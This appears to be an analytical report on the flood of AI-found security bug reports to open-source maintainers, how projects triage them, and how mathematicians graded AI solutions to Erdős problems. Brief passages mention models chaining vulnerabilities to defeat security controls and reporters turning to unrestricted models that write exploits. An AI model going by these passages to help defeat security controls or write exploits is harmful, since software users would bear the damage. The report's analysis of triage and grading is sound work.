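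The reviewed findings are also far from a random sample. In May, Claude had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates (27%) as high or critical, but 1,752 of the about 1,900 findings assessed by then had such a rating. The true positive rate therefore mostly describes findings that Claude considered serious. Lower-rated candidates might have a higher or lower rate, so multiplying this one by 37,966 would not give a sound estimate of the number of real vulnerabilities among all the candidates.

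The May update reports that checkers reviewed 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. About 28% were real but less serious, and about 9% were not real. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates that the model had rated as high or critical, and projected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This is a fairer extrapolation than one across candidates of every rating, because it compares findings with the same rating, but it assumes that the unreviewed candidates are as likely to be serious as those the checkers reviewed first.

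By November, Claude's ratings appeared to agree much better with the firms', but this may reflect which findings were compared. The comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Because the company puts serious flaws first, many findings that the firms downgraded may never have entered the ledger. Claude and the firms chose the same level for 88% of the 1,868 findings that both had rated. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 1,373 (96%) high or critical. Even in this favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

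Maintainers tend to rate flaws lower still. For the ledger findings that had both ratings in September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes this to projects having their own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a flaw.

### Why maintainers have patched so few

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Its reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure window, so many fixes were yet to come. Its count probably missed some fixes, because maintainers don't always publish an advisory, and when they don't, Anthropic has to rely on Claude to search for the change. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

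The disclosure window was a good explanation in May but a weak one by 2 November, when every report from before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known fix. Removing the early reports that later proved to be duplicates would lower that share, but some patches must belong to newer reports, which would raise it.

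VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Garrity searched CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes and found 442 CVEs for flaws credited to Anthropic. Anthropic lists 230 for the findings in its ledger. A gap this large suggests that the company's own records are incomplete and may omit some fixes, even though a CVE does not prove that a fix exists and some of the 442 may come from other work by Anthropic's staff.

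The figures also fit the claim that maintainers are overloaded. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports by May and 71% by November, although part of the fall may reflect reports that had just arrived. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average includes only bugs that have been patched, so it leaves out those that wait longest.

### VulnCheck's 217 fixes

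On 9 November VulnCheck called the results "a staggering failure". It counted 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, only 15 more than in September, along with about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Poireault (2026) reported the criticism two days later in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment by then.

The ledger's count of 217 fixed flaws and the dashboard's count of 629 patched ones can both be right. Besides the 217 entries marked "fixed", the ledger had 4,866 marked "disclosed", meaning the maintainer had the report. The total is 5,083, four fewer than the number of reports on the dashboard. The two records therefore seem to cover the same reports, so about 400 flaws that Anthropic counts as patched must still be marked "disclosed" in the ledger.

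Anthropic's publication policy explains only part of this gap. The policy has been to wait 45 days after a patch before releasing full details, so that users have time to install it. When Garrity looked in early September, the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. The 45 days had run out for all 421 by November, yet the ledger still showed only 217. Anthropic seems to be well behind with its publishing. The 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, though outsiders can inspect only 217. VulnCheck's 15 new fixes in two months are really 15 new publications, since the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period.

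VulnCheck's argument about the duplicates is weaker. It takes their sudden increase as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. But Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as a ledger entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If the bug was already known, Anthropic marks the entry "withdrawn". It also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, because the new text needs a new hash, so not all of the 419 withdrawals were mistakes.

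Maintainers still have to spend time on these duplicates. Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. In November it counted only 3,225 direct reports, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings. This suggests about a third of the raw reports repeated another report or should not have been sent in that form. If the unreviewed candidates include repeats at a similar rate, the backlog contains far fewer separate bugs than candidates.

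Other evidence better supports the worry about rediscovery. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, and Anthropic now sees more cases in which different people find the same bug.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs. This is weak evidence that the flaws are harmless, because the project is meant to get them fixed before attackers find them, and most of the findings are still secret.

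### Owners who fix their own code

Companies that searched their own software fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. By the same date in May, the open-source maintainers who had received Anthropic's reports had released a total of 97 patches. Those reports had gone to 281 projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

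Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that businesses use to scan their own code and get proposed fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source scan. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code. Their engineers can make changes as soon as they believe a finding, whereas an outside report has to go through coordinated disclosure and usually ends up with a volunteer.

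The comparison is rough because Anthropic does not report the severity of the 2,100 flaws or the number of findings that customers rejected, and a business that buys a scanner has presumably assigned staff to handle the results. Still, Mozilla used the same model as the open-source scan, so the model's accuracy is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

### Shorter deadlines and unreviewed reports

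Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from 16 November, gives maintainers 30 days before the company publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw and 45 days for all others, down from 90. The change applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the company can no longer expect flaws to stay private for three months. It also expects models to help with the fixes. For serious flaws already past the old deadline, it is giving maintainers 30 more days before publication.

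Anthropic's full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows another 14 days if a maintainer is making progress, and the company promises to agree on a manageable pace before it sends many findings to one project. But most reports from before 22 May seem to have had no patch after five months. Unless maintainers become much faster, a 30-day window will make many flaws public before they are fixed.

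The new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic launched a separate service for those, OSS Scanner, on 8 October, saying it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". A maintainer applies on GitHub and supplies a file that builds the project. Claude scans the code, and AI agents cross-check the findings. Nobody at Anthropic or the six firms reads the reports before the maintainer receives them in one email, as curl did.

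These findings have no deadline, but if Anthropic later confirms a finding by hand, a 90-day window may begin. Projects can pause the reports or leave. The terms of service, as Cornelißen describes them, make the maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch, require them to keep a report secret until they have fixed the flaw, and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000.

Some maintainers welcome the arrangement. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying that Anthropic's reports, including the raw ones, were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. Arapov also said that an engineer can verify a finding right away if it comes with a working exploit. Having maintainers review the reports also saves a step, since they have to assess each one even after a firm has confirmed it. But the published test of 97 findings covered only high and critical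 ones, so it doesn't show how many minor reports a project will receive or how many will be worth fixing. Nearly all of curl's 45 reports were minor.

Cornelißen objects that the service helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) does say the service is for projects already able to keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A library that two people maintain in the evenings has to wait until one of the firms gets to its findings, though it may benefit indirectly if larger projects that opt in take up less of the firms' time. Cornelißen also points out that without a deadline, a report of a real flaw can sit unread in a maintainer's inbox with nobody following up. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe the opposite approach, a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings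 to 99 checked reports for six projects.

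## How other software projects sort the reports

Open-source maintainers also hear from security companies, hobbyists and AI agents that file reports by themselves. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios in March 2026 that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month, but that some were now getting hundreds at once. Many projects responded during 2026 with rules about which reports a person should review. Some projects judge a report by its evidence, and others by who sent it. Projects have also changed what they pay for, or had an AI read the reports first.

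### The Linux kernel: public fixes, private exploits

Willy Tarreau, who helps run the Linux kernel's private security list, described the growth in reports in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced on 3 April. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, an increase he attributed entirely to AI slop. From January 2026 the list received five to ten a day, more than ten times the original rate, and most of these reports were correct. The team had to bring in more maintainers. It also began to see duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before.

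Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in a May announcement quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). People on the list spent all their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month ago. Torvalds argued that a bug found with AI is hardly a secret, because other people are finding the same bugs with the same tools. Handling it on a private list makes the duplication worse, since reporters can't see each other's reports.

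The kernel's developers wrote this reasoning into their reporting guide and expanded it in late November. Under the procedure described in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), someone who finds a bug with AI posts the fix publicly, with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers of the affected code, with a pointer to the public fix. A public fix also goes through automated tests and an automated reviewer called Sashiko, both of which a privately sent fix would skip (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*).

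A public fix, like curl's public issues, can show attackers where to look before users have installed it. The risk is greatest when only one person has found the flaw. The kernel team rarely gets an AI-found bug from only one reporter, but other projects may have less overlap. A Node.js maintainer who handles 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI, usually sees three to five duplicates, so most of those flaws came from only one reporter. Attackers may also have found them, since an attacker has no reason to report a flaw.

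The surge in bug reports may not last. In *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) quotes Tarreau, who suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones. If he was right, the reports could be clearing a long backlog of old mistakes. In November, Torvalds suggested that the worst of the related flood of patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

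### QEMU: more people to read the reports

QEMU is a program that imitates a whole computer, so one machine can run software meant for another. Its security reports used to go to an email address that one volunteer looked after. In June 2026 the project moved them to the tracker it uses for ordinary bugs, where reporters must mark them confidential so only project members can see them. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, explains that the old arrangement had become unsustainable and the new one at least lets more volunteers share the triage.

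This change doesn't reject any reports, so it can't screen out a valid one, but a valid report can still go unaddressed later. Nearly half of the open confidential issues concern parts of QEMU that have too few maintainers, and Bennée says nobody is likely to look at these issues, even though the team has triaged them. About two-thirds of QEMU's code has maintainers who can review patches and sort bugs. AI tools search the rest just as readily, and old faults are most likely to have survived there.

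The reports QEMU receives have also become harder to dismiss. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words and included a test program. A developer who read it for a while could work out that QEMU stops when it receives a corrupted copy of a running machine's state. Bennée couldn't tell whether the problem was serious and thought it would probably need a specialist's opinion.

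### How much of the incoming work is slop

Two attempts to measure the problem across many projects give very different impressions. The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, and *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reported the results in October. Respondents estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three, and maintainers there named burnout as their main worry.

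Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, instead counted the pull requests that maintainers had openly called slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull request titles and labels containing terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then stayed about level. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, accounted for 42% of the total.

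The survey's figure of one in four probably overestimates slop, because it comes from people's impressions and counts good AI-generated code together with bad code of any origin. The count of 1,786 is certainly too low, because most maintainers who reject a bad pull request don't label it. Raskin and colleagues treat it as a minimum. But both sources suggest that the burden is very uneven, so a rule that suits Transformers may be unnecessary for most projects.

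The reasons maintainers gave show how much of this sorting a program could do. A pull request can appear in more than one row.

| Reason maintainers gave | Pull requests | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
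| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Not enough evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | 56 |
| Did not build or failed automatic checks | 42 | 40 |

A program can check whether code builds or a test is missing, but these were among the less common reasons. Someone who knows the project has to decide whether a change is pointless or makes sense. Maintainers, or less often bots or the authors, closed nearly 98% of the flagged pull requests without merging them, half of those within about six hours. In a study from before AI coding tools, projects accepted about 85% of all pull requests. The low acceptance rate does not show that the maintainers were right, because the same people usually applied the label and made the decision, so a good change wrongly called slop would look the same in these data as a bad one.

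### Filtering by evidence

A project can require proof before it acts on a report, as Linux kernel developers do by requiring a reproducer. The kernel's documentation also tells people who use AI to test the reproducer thoroughly, and to doubt their finding if the AI can't produce one. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, advises its projects to give low priority to any report without a working demonstration.

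AI can also produce convincing but useless demonstrations. CNCF's contributors have seen some that don't compile. Others copy part of a project's code into a new program and attack the copy, which doesn't show that anyone could reach the flaw in the real application, so a maintainer has to read the demonstration as well as run it.

The requirement can also hold back valid reports. Some AI models refuse to write exploits, and in that case CNCF tells reporters to write their own. A careful reporter without that skill may be unable to prove a real finding, while someone with an unrestricted model doesn't have this problem. Flaws that depend on rare hardware pose a similar problem. If a proposed fix can't be tested because the hardware is rare, the kernel's developers consider the bug unlikely to be a security matter.

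A reproducer doesn't show whether a fault matters, so projects increasingly publish a threat model, a statement of which attacks the software is supposed to resist. Tarreau (2026) wrote one for the kernel in *Documentation*, a set of patches from May. Under this model, for example, the kernel is supposed to prevent an ordinary user from reading another user's private files or shutting down the system. The model excludes most attacks that need physical access to the machine, a maliciously built disk image or a fake USB device, as well as anything an administrator already has permission to do. Developers still want to hear about faults that allow only these excluded attacks, but they treat them as ordinary bugs.

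The most questionable exclusion covers weaknesses that help an attacker only after another flaw has let them in. Kernel developers don't count getting past a second line of defence as a vulnerability by itself. This makes sense when each report is unrelated to the others, but CNCF notes that Anthropic has described models combining several vulnerabilities into one attack and defeating standard security controls along the way. A project that sorts reports one at a time could give every part of such an attack a low priority.

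The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* proposes asking for a different kind of evidence. Reporters would supply the prompt they gave the AI, the model's name, the exact version of the code, and the number of attempts. A maintainer could then tell a focused investigation from a request for anything that looked alarming. This could help the maintainer decide which report to read first, but a careless prompt can turn up a real flaw, a careful one can produce a false report, and a reporter could invent the prompt.

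### Filtering by sender

Screening reports by sender is much faster than testing their claims. Raskin and colleagues found several versions of this approach in the projects they studied and in GitHub's new settings, and the kernel has a milder one.

| Rule | Where | Whom it can wrongly stop or delay |
|---|---|---|
| A bot flags new accounts and those that copy many projects within a day | Transformers | A newcomer with a good fix |
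| No generative AI in a first contribution | Transformers | A newcomer who used AI carefully |
| Someone must vouch for a new contributor | Ghostty, a terminal program | A person who knows nobody there |
| A cap on open pull requests per outsider | An option on GitHub since June 2026 | A productive contributor waiting for reviews |
| A first report must go alone, and questions need answers within seven days | Linux kernel | A reporter who is away for a week |

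A cap works against people or agents that send dozens of changes, like the person in the study who opened 52 of the flagged pull requests. But 1,074 people opened the 1,786 flagged pull requests, and most opened just one, so even a limit of one open pull request would have let most of them through. Checking the age of an account would catch more of them, but people can open new accounts, as curl learned with banned reporters, and a patient spammer can wait until an account is old enough to pass.

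The objection to these filters is that an honest newcomer looks much like a careless one. Both have a new account, no record with the project and nobody to vouch for them. Open-source projects recruit their future maintainers from newcomers. Bennée writes that QEMU sustains its developer community partly through people who come to fix one annoying bug and end up staying. If a bot closes that first fix, the project may lose a future maintainer without knowing it.

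Defenders of the filters can answer that newcomers also suffer when maintainers have no time for them. In the Linux Foundation survey, most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to take part, but those who said new contributors now need more mentoring outnumbered those who said they need less. The people who would mentor them are already reviewing the longer queue. A good rule can also slow newcomers down without excluding them. The kernel's rule requires first-time reporters to wait until someone confirms that their report is in good shape before sending another, which is a small burden for an honest person and stops a program from sending a hundred at once.

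This answer works better for pull requests than for security reports. A project loses very little by rejecting a newcomer's spelling correction, but it leaves its users exposed if it rejects a newcomer's report of a serious flaw. The kernel's seven-day rule seems to suit security reports better because it tests whether a person stands behind the report. Robinson told Axios that many reporters can no longer answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they send in. Maintainers can learn more about a report from a wrong or missing answer than from the age of the account that sent it.

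Asking people to declare their use of AI doesn't sort reports reliably. Contributors disclosed it from the start in only 14% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 2% after a maintainer asked. About one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey said they never mention it. The kernel's rule for AI-found bugs also depends on honest disclosure, since a reporter who wants private handling can leave out how they found the bug.

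### Filtering by money

Projects that pay for reports can change what they pay for. curl stopped paying altogether, and frenck.dev's *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions* credits this with reducing the worst of the slop. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* proposes paying only for patches or confirmed high-severity flaws. Reporters would then earn nothing for submitting many trivial findings.

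Neither change affects people who report for other reasons. Some want a public record of their skills, and companies run scanners as part of their business. Ronacher, who works on an AI coding tool called Pi, says he has seen cases in which people didn't realise that their software had filed an issue. Those people were not responding to a bounty. Ending payment can also drive away skilled researchers, as Stenberg expected at curl, and a project can't count the flaws they would have found.

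### Letting another AI read first

Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. QEMU is trying AI for sending each bug to the right developer. CNCF suggests two passes for security reports. In the first, a maintainer gives an AI the report and the project's threat model, and asks which of the project's protections, if any, the flaw would break. In the second, AI tries to reproduce the flaw in full.

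In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), a maintainer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, describes going through each report with an AI agent on a separate virtual machine. The maintainer repeatedly challenges the agent's conclusions. Usually this ends with a long explanation, written for the AI on the reporter's side, of why the reported behaviour is outside the threat model. More rarely, the agent convinces the maintainer that the flaw is real.

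After accepting reports that turned out to be wrong, the maintainer deliberately set a much higher bar. This saves time but makes valid reports more likely to be rejected. An agent that backs down when challenged repeatedly could abandon a correct finding as easily as a false one. The maintainer pays much closer attention after realising that a person wrote the report, so a real flaw sent by an unattended agent is the least likely to be accepted.

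In the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, which cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports, GitHub and Microsoft did the screening before they sent anything to maintainers. They used a system with the codename MDASH, which Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) had introduced in May. A Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps:

1. A Microsoft security model scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.
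2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix.
4. Only then did the maintainers receive a report.

The manual checks took an average of about two days per project. That is about an hour of work per report sent if it means two days of one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. An ImageMagick maintainer said that understanding an ordinary security report takes 30 minutes to an hour before repair can start, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. The pilot therefore moved expert work from volunteers to paid staff rather than replacing it with AI.

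By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only once its fix is released. By that standard, 14% of the pilot's flaws were patched, compared with 12% of the reported flaws in Anthropic's programme, though the reports in the two programmes had not been waiting equally long. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on the maintainers' limited time. Better screening can reduce the time they spend reading reports, but somebody still has to test and release every fix.

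At most about 5% of the raw findings became reports, since "thousands" means at least 2,000. Many of the others may have been duplicates, so this is not an error rate for the scanner. It also doesn't show how many real flaws the screening rejected. To estimate that, the researchers would have to check a random sample of the rejected findings as thoroughly as the ones they kept.

### What a missed report could cost: PHP in October 2026

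On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

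SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but it knew of no mass exploitation. PHP's developers had not missed the reports, so the damage from missing them can only be inferred. If a filter had discarded both reports, as a blanket ban on AI-found reports would have, website owners would have had no fix to install when the news leaked or when someone else found the same flaws.

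A filter saves maintainers time, but if it misses a real flaw, most of the harm falls on the people who use the software. A quick first reading for severity, like curl's, reduces that risk. A claim that a stranger could take over a web server then gets a proper check, even if the report is tediously long, comes from a new account and lacks a reproducer.

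## The Erdős problems: grading AI solutions by hand

Most mathematical proofs don't come with code that can be run to check them, so someone has to read them. Mathematicians have read large numbers of AI answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996) and published the results. Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers and left unsolved problems scattered through them. He offered between $10 and several thousand dollars for some of the solutions.

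### How a private list became a test of AI

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started listing the problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put a couple of hundred on a website mainly for his own use. Each problem has a page that marks it as open or solved, and since August 2025 visitors have been able to comment. The research group Epoch AI counted 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved.

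Feng and colleagues quote a working definition of "open" that requires only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Bloom also had to choose the most sensible reading when Erdős had worded a question unclearly.

The list suited AI developers because most of the problems are short and belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, where language models do comparatively well. Some problems are as easy as a student exercise, while specialists have failed for decades to solve others, so weak systems can solve something and strong ones still have room to improve. Because the difficulty varies so much, the number of problems a system has solved is a poor measure of how good it is.

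### Answers that were already in print

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more. Sellke wrote accurately that the ten were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", but later deleted the post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found references that solved them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had also posted about the work, later said in a statement quoted by Marcus that he was excited about help with navigating existing knowledge, not about AI making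 discoveries on its own.

The searches themselves were useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists the ten problems, along with published partial progress on ten others, and notes that mathematicians had wasted effort on questions that someone had already answered. Readers can check that a problem was already solved by opening the cited paper, but it is much harder to check that a solution is new, because no search can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist.

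On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof for Problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers whose share of the numbers up to *N* shrinks to zero as *N* grows. It asks whether one can always write the members of such a set as sums of two numbers from a second set that has far fewer than √*N* members up to *N*. The answer is no, and within hours another user pointed out that this followed from a theorem Erdős himself had published with D. J. Newman in 1977, before he posed the question.

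Problem 397 had an even humbler source. Let *c*(*m*) be the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of such numbers equal another product made from different ones. There are infinitely many, starting with

*c*(3) × *c*(4) × *c*(50) = *c*(2) × *c*(6) × *c*(49)

The DeepMind system found a formula that gives one such equation for every whole number from 3 upward. GPT-5.2 Pro found the same formula independently, working with Aristotle, a program that writes formal proofs. The problem later turned out to be essentially a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and someone on a forum had called it "too easy".

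Problem 1089 shows why reading the proof doesn't settle whose idea it was. The problem is to find how many points in *d*-dimensional space guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. The answer was in a remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they had solved an Erdős problem. The DeepMind system never opened that paper during its run, but the paper's sequel appears many times in its log. A model may reproduce something from its training data without attribution, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

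### Correct answers to a different question

Problem 654 asks whether, among any *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. DeepMind's system, Aletheia, placed points on the two axes, at plus and minus powers of 2 on one and plus and minus powers of 3 on the other. Each point is equally far from the two points in any plus-minus pair on the other axis, so no point has more than three-quarters of *n* different distances to the others. The answer to the question as Bloom's site stated it is therefore no.

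But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this arrangement. Aletheia identified the condition and tried to solve that version too, but its solution was wrong. The researchers counted the result as a partial solution.

Erdős made the mistake himself in Problem 75. It asks for an infinite network that needs uncountably many colours if linked points must differ in colour, but in which every large finite piece contains many points with no links between them. Aletheia answered this correctly using a theorem from 2020. Outside experts then told the team that the intended problem also limits how many points the network may have. Bloom's site had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated the problem.

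More often, Aletheia used the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term such as "convolution", because nobody had given it the definitions used on Bloom's site. This often made the problem trivial.

### What the graders found

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, with its built-in verifier, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

| Stage or verdict | Answers | Share of those graded |
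|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 | |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | |
| Graded by mathematicians | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| New, at least in part | 4 | 2% |

The last two rows are subsets of the 63 technically correct answers. Of these 63, 50 (79%) did not address the question Erdős meant to ask. The success rate is nearly one in three if a grader checks only the logic, but one in 50 if only new mathematics counts.

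Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, first narrowed the answers that had passed Aletheia's verifier to 27 candidates. They worked quickly, accepting that this made their judgements less reliable. Specialists then examined the 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new. Nobody graded the 488 answers that had failed the verifier, so the study does not show how many valid solutions it rejected.

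The mathematicians graded about 15 answers for each one that addressed the intended question, and 50 for each new result. Feng and colleagues credit 18 of the paper's 24 authors with mathematical contributions, but they don't report how many of them graded answers or how many hours they spent. If each answer took only an hour on average, grading would have taken about 15 hours per useful answer and 50 per new result, not counting the slow search for earlier solutions.

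Graders also had to decide which errors mattered. For Problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem that the researchers could not find and used the wrong exponents from a similar one. The argument still worked with the right exponents, so they accepted it. Problem 1040 has two parts. Aletheia answered the first with a simple example, but its answer to the second relied on a published result that holds only under extra assumptions, so the researchers rejected that part.

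Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to Problem 1051 and never agreed on whether it was correct. The problem is to determine whether the sum 1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + … must be irrational when *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, … is a rapidly growing sequence of whole numbers. At one important step, Aletheia relied on "standard comparison theorems" without proving or citing them. Four graders thought any specialist could fill in the step, and the fifth marked the answer wrong. The researchers eventually published a solution from a different run, which Barreto formalised in Lean. Aletheia was right that the sum is irrational, but the disagreement shows that whether an answer counts as "technically correct" depends partly on who grades it.

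The number of new results kept falling as people found earlier work, though none was lost to a mathematical error. At one point the researchers thought they had nine, but they and outside experts then found earlier solutions to some of them. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, one of the site's most active members, noticed that the solution to Problem 935 used a construction he had posted under another problem in November. The researchers found no sign that Aletheia had seen his comment, but they reclassified the result as a rediscovery. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still lists five new solutions and eight old ones for the study, apparently the split before this correction.

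The researchers think that none of the four remaining results would be enough for a research paper on its own, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems, except perhaps 1051. Those experts had not looked at the problems, so the AI saved them some attention, but grading its solutions took a good deal of attention from other people.

A second DeepMind team avoided grading proofs by hand by having its system write them in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that the system attempted 353 open problems and solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost of each attempt, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or roughly $10,000.

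### Keeping count

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki page that records AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It sorts them into categories, so a reader can distinguish a new proof from a literature search. A problem can have several rows, for instance when two people solve it with different models, so there are more rows than problems. *From Solvers to Research* treats the page as a register of varied activity, which is fair. The page doesn't measure how often AI succeeds, because nobody has to record a failed attempt.

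Much of the checking happens in the comments on Bloom's site, where volunteers look for errors and earlier solutions. After his second mistaken announcement, Barreto asked members to search the literature more thoroughly. His friend Liam Price, who left university before finishing his degree, says he can't verify the proofs he gets from AI, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can. The two later co-wrote a paper with Tao and others solving Problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another.

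Others post work that nobody has checked. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now send papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and approved, "but no human has read it, and no human is going to read it." The site has also lost some of its best readers. Tao has stepped away to concentrate on other work, and Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more because he sees no point now that AI can do it.

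Bloom's site listed 420 problems as solved at the end of October 2025 and 565 in August 2026, an increase of about 15 a month. In the 20 months before September 2025, the rate was between five and six a month. The recent increase includes problems that people solved without AI, and perhaps some that were already solved when Bloom added them.

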